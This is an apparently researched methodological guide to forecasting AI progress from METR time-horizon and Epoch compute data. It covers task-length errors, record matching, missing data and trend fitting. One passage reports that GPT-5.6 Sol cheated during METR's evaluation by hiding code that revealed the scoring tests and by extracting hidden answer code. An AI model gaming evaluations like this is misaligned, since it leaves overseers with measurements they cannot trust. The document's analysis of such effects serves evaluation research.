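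METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the best AI models. To estimate by how much, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave the 30% reduction in the table. A simpler test, which capped task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%.

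METR also makes an error in the opposite direction by ignoring failed human attempts. It ignores them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but someone giving up after six hours may be evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failed attempts in METR's data raised horizons by 28–47%. Applying both this correction and METR's 30% reduction for noise would leave the horizons between 10% lower and 3% higher, so correcting only one of the two errors could make the estimate worse.

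**Public tasks.** About 15% of the tasks are publicly available, so an AI model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out makes little difference to the 50% horizon for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6's falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop comes from the RE-Bench problems, including one where Opus 4.6 succeeded every time after Opus 4.5 had never succeeded.

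Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems of this type, so METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. Even so, a few tasks account for three-quarters of a doubling, or about three months of progress if horizons double every four months.

### Errors in the level and errors in the growth rate

A forecast needs a current time horizon and a doubling time, and the doubling time is much more reliable. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. But if the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, all the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3.

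If the time horizon doubles every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in its present value shifts a forecast by about five months. A 10% error in the doubling time would shift the forecast as much only for a target 12 doublings away. For a target a few doublings away, the error in the present value therefore matters more.

The growth rate could still be wrong if the errors depend on task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, long tasks would look too short, and the data would understate recent progress. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a similar concern that missing human times for long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

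Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects more broadly that the human sample is very small and biased, and that the tasks are too artificial to show whether AI will replace workers. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, and rarely punish mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences, and its co-author agrees that top engineers would be faster than the people in the sample. If those people were consistently slow, that would mainly affect the level of the time horizons. The artificial tasks are a more serious problem for forecasts about ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on only 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

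Horizons also vary greatly between types of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A 40-fold gap is 5.3 doublings, or 21 months at four months each. A forecast for office work that started from METR's software figure could therefore be nearly two years too early, even if both horizons were growing at the same rate.

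### Where the task suite runs out

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. None of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours, so they barely limit how high the estimates for the best models can go. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model's point estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

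In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. A forecaster should store this value as a lower bound. A program that kept only the number 16 would place Mythos Preview just above Opus 4.6, however capable it was. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours, well within the range of the tasks. The 80% series can therefore continue for longer, although it depends more on the shape of the curve.

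A second problem arose when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

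| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of handling cheating has a weakness. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting interval for the time horizon extends past five years of full-time work.

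The three estimates differ so much partly because they all depend on extending the curve from a few long tasks. If the slope were 0.6 in each case, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours would correspond to success rates of 36%, 63% and 79% on a 30-hour task. With only a few tasks near that length, how a small number of attempts were scored could account for most of the difference.

If a forecaster sets a target of 167 hours and assumes a doubling time of four months, the standard score would imply that a model reaches the target around October 2027. The 71-hour estimate would move that date to late November 2026, and under the highest estimate GPT-5.6 Sol would already have passed the target. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of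 the art. That judgement is reasonable, but a forecaster can't use it as new evidence for the trend, because METR partly relied on the trend to make it.

### Which models are missing

METR warns readers not to treat its list as "a complete record of the most capable models". METR tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, but it also tests some models out of curiosity or to answer a research question.

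The gaps are unlikely to be random. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. METR is less likely to get a reliable estimate for a model that cheats often or can do nearly all the tasks. In early September, its list still had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. The series may therefore be least complete for the models that would show the fastest progress, and the highest time horizon in the file isn't necessarily the highest of any existing model.

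### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published a wider set of tests of AI models' ability to do work relevant to AI research and development. Forecasters should use that update, by Kinniment and colleagues, for METR's current results and treat the values above as historical. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR also added more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement.

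Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the AI models were weaker at judgement than at coding. In one test, the models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another test, the models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning is easiest to apply when a computer can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to a choice such as which research direction to pursue, where success may take months to become clear or be hard to define. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

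This matters for forecasts of automated AI research, because researchers have to decide what to study as well as write the code. The evaluation-design test can't supply a doubling time for that judgement. If every design fails, a forecaster can't tell whether AI is one year or ten years from producing a useful one. Extending the time-horizon trend to all of AI research therefore assumes that AI's judgement will improve at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found that AI improved at a similar rate on messier tasks, which gives that assumption some support, but their finding dates from 2025 and comes from tasks with automatic scoring.

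The longer tasks should help with the ceiling if their lengths are accurate. Measuring those lengths is expensive because it means paying several people to spend weeks on one task, but researchers' estimates have larger errors than measured times. If METR's earlier error rates also apply to the new tasks, one in five estimated lengths would be wrong by more than a factor of 4, or two doublings.

Kinniment and colleagues explain in one appendix how they estimated difficulty and timed people, and in another they give diagnostics for the time horizons. Maintainers should read both, along with the robustness checks, before importing the new values. A third appendix covers the modelling method for an index called MCI. MCI values should go in a separate column from the time horizons, because a one-point change in an index can't be converted to a doubling in hours unless someone has measured how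 the two relate.

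## Joining compute and capability records

To estimate how capability depends on compute, a forecaster needs both figures for the same AI system. The two figures are usually in different tables, which may differ in how they name systems, date them, or split them into versions. Even after careful matching, few recent systems have both.

### Matching one system across tables

Epoch AI's database of AI models uses each model's best-known name as its key, which should be unique. Capability data needs a separate key for each version, because developers often update a model without renaming it. A table that Epoch AI published in 2026, alongside an analysis of GPT-4's lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has such a key. The table also joins compute to index scores, and its rows include examples of most of the ways a match can go wrong.

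| Difficulty | Example | Effect of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| One display name for two versions | "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Jun 2025)" covers the May version (142.6) and the June version (146.2) | The score can be 3.6 points off |
| Two dates | OpenAI's o3 has a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025 | The model can appear nearly four months early |
| Several reasoning settings | Claude 3.7 Sonnet has at least five rows with the same compute and score | One model counts five times in a fit |
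| Several hosting companies | Kimi K2.5 has a second row for the copy that Fireworks runs | One model counts twice |
| Fine-tuned versions | DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B builds on a Llama model but has no compute figure | A program may borrow the Llama figure without saying so |

The Gemini error may come from the version's identifier, which ends in "05-06" and can be read as 6 May or 5 June. Epoch AI measures frontier progress at 14 points a year, so 3.6 points is about three months' worth.

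Reasoning settings also affect what a score describes. For the ECI, Epoch AI combines a model's best results only across versions with the same name and release day, but those results may come from different settings. METR's time horizon comes from a particular agent set-up. A row with both figures may therefore describe the same model run in different ways.

Fine-tuning can change a model's score a lot while barely changing its compute. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.0 in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The March 2025 update scored 137.1 with the same compute figure. R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, scored 139.7 with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who confused V3 with R1 would get the compute wrong by only 6% but the capability wrong by nearly six months of progress. The database names a base model for only 709 of its 3,731 entries, so a maintainer often has to look for the base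 model elsewhere.

Matching records by model name alone can distort a forecast. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The June 2024 version scores 130.0 and has a compute estimate of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, while the October version scores 134.3 and has no compute estimate. A program that matches only on the name could put the October score in the June row. The index would then appear to have risen by 6.7 points a year since GPT-4, which scored 125.8 in March 2023, instead of 3.3. Extending the trend from those two models would put the next 20-point gain three years away instead of six. The error would matter less in a fit with more models.

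The same confusion would matter more when refitting the index, because the June version is one of the two models used to set its scale. Assigning 130 to the October version instead would stretch the scale by 28%, so growth of 14 points a year would become 18.

A short procedure avoids most of these mistakes:

1. Use the developer's version identifier as the key, and keep a hand-checked list of the names each table uses for it. Don't match on display names or let a program guess from similar spelling.
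2. Keep one row per released version. Put settings, hosting companies and test versions in a separate table of results, and choose in advance which result to use.
3. Store the announcement, release and test-result dates separately. Use the release date for trends and the date of the result for backtests, since nobody could have used a score before it came out.
4. Attach compute only to the version it describes. If an updated model inherits a figure from its base model, mark it as inherited and treat it as a lower bound.
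5. After the join, check that no version appears twice, and read the list of unmatched rows.

Some dates in Epoch's database are placeholders. If only the month is known, the entry gets the 15th, and if only the year is known, it gets 1 July, which could be up to six months off. The Python library for Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) is a better starting point for joining records than the CSV files, which lose the links between tables.

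### Costa's audit

In August 2026, Costa published an audit of whether public records can support forecasts of this kind. He had set out to forecast AI milestones and found that he couldn't relate capability to compute without strong extra assumptions. He took 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, and recorded which had a training compute figure and which had a time horizon under METR's TH1.1. The compute figures came mainly from Epoch AI and from Our World in Data's copy of Epoch's data. His counts imply this breakdown:

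| | Both figures | Compute only | Horizon only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 7 | 1 | 19 | 27 |
| Open-weight | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a horizon figure. Only seven systems had both figures, compared with about 18 expected if having one were unrelated to having the other.

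The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records his original analysis needed, so the percentages describe only his sample. About 69% of his systems have a compute figure, compared with 38% of entries in Epoch's database. All his open-weight systems have a compute figure, but Epoch's table has none for some recent open-weight models, such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2.

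The finding that no open-weight system had a horizon also depends on his choice of TH1.1. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's older TH1 data, lists horizons of 2.2 minutes for Qwen 2 72B and 5.2 minutes for Qwen 2.5 72B. Both are open-weight models with compute figures in Epoch's table. A forecaster could add them after putting the two versions of METR's test on one scale, but Costa found the link between the versions uncertain too. The newest closed models would still lack compute figures.

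### Why the missing figures matter

These values are not missing at random. Compute figures are most complete for open models, and their availability also depends on the developer and the year. Horizons exist only for the models METR chooses to test, most of which are closed, so they are most complete for closed models.

**Dropping incomplete rows** is the default in much statistical software. In Epoch's 2026 table, it would remove GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3) and Claude Fable 5 (161.0), leaving GPT-5 (150.0) as the highest-scoring model. The forecaster would lose the latest 11 points of progress, made over almost ten months. This would do little harm if the relationship between compute and capability were the same for the dropped models as for the rest. But developers now rely more on post-training, so the relationship may have changed for exactly those models.

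**Imputing values** means filling each blank with an estimate. This keeps the newest models in the dataset but can introduce large errors. If a forecaster had estimated GPT-5's compute by applying the usual fivefold annual growth to GPT-4's, the result would have been about 10^27 FLOP, 15 times Epoch's current estimate of 6.6 × 10^25. Epoch labels its estimate Speculative and gives a wide interval with an upper end of about 2 × 10^27, so the imputed value would be within the range but near the top.

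Filling each blank with a single number also makes the final forecast look too certain, because the software treats guesses as measurements. Multiple imputation fills the blanks many times with different plausible values and refits the model each time. The resulting range better reflects uncertainty about the missing values, but the method still assumes that undisclosed runs resemble disclosed ones with similar characteristics.

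**Modelling the missingness** replaces that assumption with an explicit one about how undisclosed runs differ from disclosed ones. A forecaster could refit the model with the missing values set to a third of the imputed figure, the figure itself and triple the figure. Known limits, such as the capacity of the developer's hardware or Epoch's judgement that a model used more than 10^25 FLOP, can narrow this range. The forecaster can't tell from the records which case is right, so they should report how much the forecast date changes from case to case.

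Another option is to leave out compute and fit the time horizon against release dates. Costa accepts that such a forecast can be useful. It doesn't need the missing compute figures, but it can't show what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

### Circular compute estimates

When a compute figure comes from a model's own benchmark scores, using it to study how scores depend on compute assumes the answer.

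Suppose a developer finds a better training method and uses 10^25 FLOP to reach a score that would have required 4 × 10^25 FLOP with older methods. Someone who estimates the new model's compute from its score, using a curve fitted to older models, will record 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate places the new model exactly on the old curve, so a forecaster who fits scores against compute will see no sign of the fourfold gain in efficiency. Adding more estimates of this kind would make the fit look better without adding any evidence.

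This may have happened with GPT-4.5. Epoch's older list of large models gave it 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently estimated from benchmark scores, while the 2026 table gives 3.8 × 10^26, about six times as much. The lower figure makes GPT-4.5 look about as efficient as the models used to fit the curve. The higher figure implies that it got much less capability from each operation, and a fit based on the older figure would have hidden this difference.

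Epoch AI says to exclude such estimates from these analyses. The field used to filter them, "Training compute estimation method", can list several methods, so a filter should look for the benchmark method anywhere in the entry. Epoch's ready-joined table doesn't include this field, so anyone using that table has to add it from the main database.

Filtering makes the shortage of closed models worse. The removed rows can still be useful for other purposes, such as a rough count of models above a compute threshold.

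### Many measurements from one source

Of Costa's 71 substantive quantitative records, 52 (73%) came from METR's TH1.1 programme and only six came from peer-reviewed publications. The records came from 16 sources in total. To measure how concentrated they were, Costa squared each source's share and added the results, which gave 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the records are as concentrated as if fewer than two equal-sized sources had supplied them all.

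The 73% figure depends on how he counted records. METR's 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems make exactly 52 records, so he seems to have counted each system twice, though both horizons come from the same fitted curve. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%, which is still more than half.

Measurements from one programme can share errors, since they use the same tasks and the same estimates of how long people take. If the errors in n measurements have an average correlation of r, their mean is about as precise as the mean of this many independent measurements:

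effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors in 26 horizon estimates had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the effective number of independent estimates would be about three. These shared errors affect the estimated current level more than the estimated growth rate, unless they depend on task length.

Copies of METR's horizons, such as those from Epoch AI and *AI Doubling Rate*, can hide this dependence. A joined table should therefore have separate fields for the organisation that first measured or estimated each figure and the site it was downloaded from.

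### Using model families with known compute

Open model families can make up for some of the missing data. Developers often release a model in several sizes, trained with similar methods but different amounts of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to test whether time horizons rise steadily with training compute when the methods stay the same.

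They estimated the Qwen models' horizons from scores on other benchmarks, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR warns that the data for many of those benchmarks are less robust than its own. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark.

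The single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for the different starting levels. The figure rose to 95% after adjusting for larger models having too little training data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling compute would make the horizon 1.37 times as long. The 30 points are weaker evidence than 30 separate models would be, because the same model can appear with several benchmarks.

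Whitfill and colleagues noticed some levelling off in the largest models but don't consider the evidence decisive. Epoch's index shows a similar pattern in Llama 3.1. The score rises by 12.6 points per tenfold increase in compute between the 8-billion-parameter model and the 70-billion one, but by only 5.2 between 70 billion and 405 billion. However, the interval for the smallest model is wide, and Meta trained all three on the same text, so the largest had less data per parameter.

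The family study supports a forecast of how horizons would grow if compute growth slowed. In the study's theory, training compute and better algorithms both lengthen horizons, and developers need compute for the experiments that improve algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. The theory assumes that AI can't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. The study estimates OpenAI's total research compute from the company's spending, which avoids matching compute to individual models. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

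In the main version of this forecast, slower compute growth delays a one-week horizon by two years. When Whitfill and colleagues allow the benefit of extra compute to shrink, the delay grows to seven years.

The families provide fairly good evidence that more compute lengthens horizons when methods stay the same. They can't show whether the same slope applies to the newest closed models, which use far more reinforcement learning, or how much compute those models used. To estimate algorithmic progress, the researchers still had to join METR's horizons to Epoch's compute figures, keeping only non-Chinese models that had both. Their estimate was about 3.5x a year, but the 95% interval runs from 1.9x to 37x. They also don't mention removing compute estimates based on benchmark scores.

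Their formula shows why the missing figures matter even when the horizon trend is well known:

growth in algorithms = growth in horizon ÷ slope − growth in training compute

Suppose horizons double every seven months and the slope, calculated from logarithmic growth rates, is 0.454. If compute in the leading models grew fivefold a year, algorithms improved 2.7-fold a year. If compute only doubled each year, algorithms improved 6.8-fold. Both cases fit the same horizon data and give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, horizons would double every 18 months in the first case and every nine or ten months in the second.

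## Fitting a trend to uncertain figures

Exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so forecasters usually take logarithms of their figures and fit a line. The slope becomes the growth rate in the forecast, and it depends partly on errors in the figures and partly on which models, period and curve the forecaster chooses.

### Errors in compute on either axis

Suppose a forecaster plots training compute against release date for 40 models, spaced evenly over six years. True compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, and models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders. The uncertainty in the slope is

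standard error = scatter ÷ (standard deviation of dates × √number of models)

The dates have a standard deviation of 1.73 years, so the slope's standard error is 0.046 and the 90% interval for annual growth is 4.2x to 5.9x. If every compute figure has the error of a Likely estimate, 0.61 orders of magnitude, and the errors are independent, the scatter rises to √(0.5² + 0.61²) = 0.79 and the interval widens to 3.8x to 6.6x. The fitted slope is still right on average, because the errors are as likely to raise it as to lower it. The forecaster doesn't have to widen the interval further for these errors, since the scatter in the recorded figures already includes them.

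The same is largely true of time horizons plotted against release date. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's calculations, the intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time barely changed.

The effect is different when compute is the predictor, as in a plot of capability scores against training compute. Errors now move the points sideways. The recorded compute figures are more spread out than the true ones, but the scores are not, so the fitted line is too flat:

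fitted slope = true slope × true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a Likely estimate has an error variance of 0.37.

| Models in the fit | Standard deviation of true compute | Share of the true slope that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A wide range of models | 1.5 orders of magnitude | 2.25 ÷ 2.62 = 0.86 |
| Frontier models only | 0.5 orders of magnitude | 0.25 ÷ 0.62 = 0.40 |

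If a tenfold increase in compute really adds 10 points to a capability index, the frontier fit would give only 4. Adding more models of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong slope.

Many forecasters also include the release date in the regression, to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. The relevant variance is then the variance among models with similar release dates, so the share can be close to 0.40 even when compute ranges over many orders of magnitude across the whole dataset.

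A slope that is too flat makes algorithmic progress look too fast. In the earlier example with Whitfill and colleagues' formula, a slope of 0.454 and fivefold compute growth implied that algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year. Multiplying the slope by 0.86 raises that estimate to 4.2-fold, and multiplying it by 0.40 gives an absurd 130-fold. Estimating the slope from open model families, as Whitfill and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem.

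The flattening formula assumes that each estimate equals the true value plus an error unrelated to that value. If Epoch's staff instead pull poorly documented figures towards what is typical for similar models, the slope will flatten less, or not at all. The confidence labels don't show which description is closer to the truth.

### Correcting for the errors

Errors-in-variables regression methods allow for error in the predictor. The simplest divides the fitted slope by the share in the table. The result depends heavily on the assumed error. For frontier models whose true figures have a standard deviation of 0.5, the fitted slope is multiplied by 2.5 if the error is Likely, but by only 1.3 if it is Confident (0.29). In practice the forecaster must also estimate the true variance, by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the recorded figures. If the difference is close to zero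 or negative, the figures contain too little information to estimate a slope.

Simulation is more flexible. The forecaster draws each uncertain input from its stated range, repeats the calculation thousands of times, and reports the spread of the results. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) did this for training costs, using ranges for chip prices, chip-hours and other inputs. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% interval for hardware and energy costs ran from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. For those trained on TPUs, whose prices Google doesn't publish, it ran from 0.2 to 5 times.

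However, simulation can flatten the slope even further. The recorded compute figures already contain errors, and drawing new values around them adds more. In the frontier example, the fitted slope would fall from 40% of its true value to 25%.

METR (2026) used this effect when it added noise to its task lengths and extrapolated back to zero noise, a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). Task length is the predictor, so noise flattens the curve relating success to length. With METR's standard curve, the correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With a curve whose slope is the same for all AI models, it lowered the horizon only from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. Much of the disagreement between the two curves therefore seems to come from noise in the task lengths.

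The extrapolation is the weak step. When METR added about as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. The choice of curve also matters, and METR used an exponential. In the compute example, an exponential through 0.40 and 0.25 extrapolates back to 0.64, but the correct answer is 1.

A Bayesian model treats the true compute of each AI model as an unknown and estimates these unknowns together with the trend. It suits Epoch's data best because it can give each row its own error and include rows with only a lower bound. The forecaster has to state beforehand how the true values are likely to be distributed, and with few data points that assumption can dominate the result.

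A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, posted on a forum in early 2026, let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. It found that a task one standard deviation harder than average was as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Because the public file has only one human time per task, the author thought that estimating the errors in those times would mostly reproduce the analyst's assumptions.

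### Errors that many figures share

All the calculations so far assume independent errors. Suppose that the 0.61 error in each compute estimate has two parts: an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude common to every estimate, perhaps from a wrong assumption about utilisation, and an independent error of 0.53. The error in the average of n estimates is

error in average = √(0.3² + 0.53² ÷ n)

With 10 models it is 0.34, and with 1,000 it is still 0.30, or a factor of two.

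An error that affects every figure equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trusted their estimate of the growth rate more than their estimate of any single time horizon.

But if the shared error grows over time, the slope is wrong. Post-training could cause this in compute data. Suppose the recorded figures were complete in 2024 but omitted half of the true total in 2026. Fivefold annual growth would then look like 3.5-fold growth, and adding more models with the same omission wouldn't reveal the mistake.

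Cottier and colleagues' cost estimates may contain a shared error of this kind. They estimated the price of every TPU generation the same way, by combining a manufacturing cost based on one Nvidia chip with the prices of comparable GPUs. With all 41 models, costs grew 2.4x a year (90% interval 2.0–2.9). Without the 19 models that depended on the TPU estimates, growth was 3.0x according to their table and 2.9x according to their text. Starting from GPT-4, which cost about $40 million by their method, growth of 3.0x a year would lead to the first billion-dollar training run about nine months earlier than growth of 2.4x. Removing the 19 models also changes which companies and years the fit represents, so the faster growth doesn't prove that the TPU prices are wrong.

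### Which models count as frontier

Cottier and colleagues started with 276 models that had compute estimates and kept those that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when they were released. Using the top 3, top 5 or top 20 instead gave similar growth rates. Epoch defines a frontier model as top 5 in one place and top 10 in another, but given these results, the inconsistency may matter little for this trend.

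One alternative rule kept the 20% of models furthest above the overall compute trend. It excluded many of the earlier models and gave a noticeably flatter trend. Cottier and colleagues preferred to rank models because the result then depends only on whether the database contains the largest ones. With a rule based on percentages or distance from the trend, adding a batch of small models can change which large ones qualify.

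Even with a fixed rule, missing data can change the sample. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of buying the hardware for a training run grew 2.5x a year. Dividing the 2.4x growth in training cost by the 1.2x growth in training time gives only 2x. They attribute the gap to the calculations using different models.

A less mechanical rule can matter a lot. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) divides the models of 2016 to 2022 into a large-scale group, which began with AlphaGo, and a regular-scale group.

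| Models from 2016 to 2022 | Number | Doubling time of training compute | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79 | 6.7 months | 3.5x |
| Regular-scale | 60 | 5.9 months | 4.1x |
| Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 months | 2.2x |

Over three years, compute grows 69-fold at the regular-scale rate and tenfold at the large-scale rate. Sevilla and colleagues called the division between regular-scale and large-scale models "an intuitive decision", which they justified afterwards with a statistical threshold, and they weren't confident in it. The large-scale doubling time is also very uncertain, with an interval of 7.9 to 25.6 months.

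Ranking models by estimated compute favours models whose compute Epoch has overestimated. Suppose ten models all used 10^26 FLOP and each has a Likely estimate. The highest of the ten estimates would typically be about nine times the true figure. If estimates become less certain as developers disclose less, this bias grows over time and makes the frontier trend too steep. A forecaster can check for it by refitting the trend with only the Confident rows, though these may leave out the newest closed models.

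### How far back to fit

Early estimates of growth in training compute varied widely with the period studied. Sevilla and colleagues cite one analysis of 15 systems from 2012 to 2018 that found a doubling time of 3.4 months. Another, covering 2018 to 2020, put it at more than two years, because GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Both analyses fitted a single trend to a small number of models.

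The same problem affects time horizons. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 31 times as long, which is 4.97 doublings. The dates below count from the model's release in November 2025.

| Period in the fit | Doubling time (January 2026 value) | Time to a 167-hour horizon | Date |
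|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days (107–161) | 650 days (532–800) | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |

The choice of period moves the date by 17 months, while the statistical interval for the since-2023 fit covers about nine months. A forecaster who reported only that interval would leave out the larger source of uncertainty. Varying the starting value across METR's interval for Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes, also moves the middle estimate between about 495 and 770 days.

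These historical values don't include METR's March correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and would add up to six weeks to the middle estimate. They also don't include the newer results that Kinniment and colleagues published in November.

A trend fitted to a short period reflects a real change in the rate sooner, but its slope is much less precise. If releases are evenly spaced, halving the period halves both the number of models and the spread of their dates, which makes the slope's standard error 2.8 times as large. METR gave no interval for its estimate of the doubling time since 2024.

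It's safer to choose the starting date for a reason unrelated to the fit, such as the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Trying many dates and keeping the one with the clearest change will find apparent accelerations in random noise. There must also be enough data before the chosen date. Epoch AI compared four capability measures and found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed one.

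### The shape of the curve

The simplest alternatives to an exponential trend make each doubling a fixed percentage shorter or longer than the last. If the first doubling takes d days and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it, then

time for n doublings = d × (r^n − 1) ÷ (r − 1)

The next table starts from 320 minutes, with a first doubling of 130.8 days.

| Shape | Time to one working month | Time to 100 working years |
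|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| Exponential | 1.8 years | 5.4 years |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 2.2 years | 11.7 years |

The trend's shape matters fairly little for a target five doublings away but a great deal for one 15 doublings away, and some models of automated AI research need targets that distant. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.6 years. METR (2026) notes that changing one assumed parameter for this kind of acceleration can move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

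Past measurements rule out some trend shapes. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear one or a hyperbolic one, in which the horizon reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also advises against fitting an S-shaped curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

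Milder curvature is much harder to detect. The Bayesian reanalysis fitted four trends to METR's newer data: an exponential, two that grow faster than exponentially, and one that levels off. All four predicted AI models' results on individual tasks equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly, and the curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon. A METR researcher objected that some of these shapes would be a poor fit to the data going back to 2019. The author then added the older models and still found little difference in fit.

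A trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last is hard to distinguish from a steady exponential. If the two agree at the start and end of 6.5 doublings, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, they differ by a factor of only about 1.5 halfway through. METR's intervals for individual time horizons are often a factor of two either way. An exponential is therefore a reasonable default for a target a few doublings away, but a forecast for a distant target should give some weight to several trend shapes.

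The scale of the time horizon can also create curvature. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. An AI improving at a constant pace would therefore pass through that range unusually quickly.

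The best models crossed most of the range in 2023 and 2024, so the scale may explain part of the acceleration in METR's data, but probably not all of it. Horizons doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, nine months later), both well above the flat range. That is slower than METR's rate since 2024 but faster than its rate since 2023, although it comes from only two models.

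### When one model changes the result

The newest model has an unusually large effect on a fitted slope because it is at the end of the line. If five models were released at equal intervals over one year, their horizons might double every 88.6 days. If the last model's horizon were twice as long, the fitted doubling time would fall to 74 days. With 11 models over three years and a doubling time of 130.8 days, the same change would reduce it only to 124 days.

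Measurements of a single model can differ by much more than a factor of two. Estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. If that model were the last of the five, the choice of scoring rule alone could cut the doubling time from 88.6 days to 47 or less.

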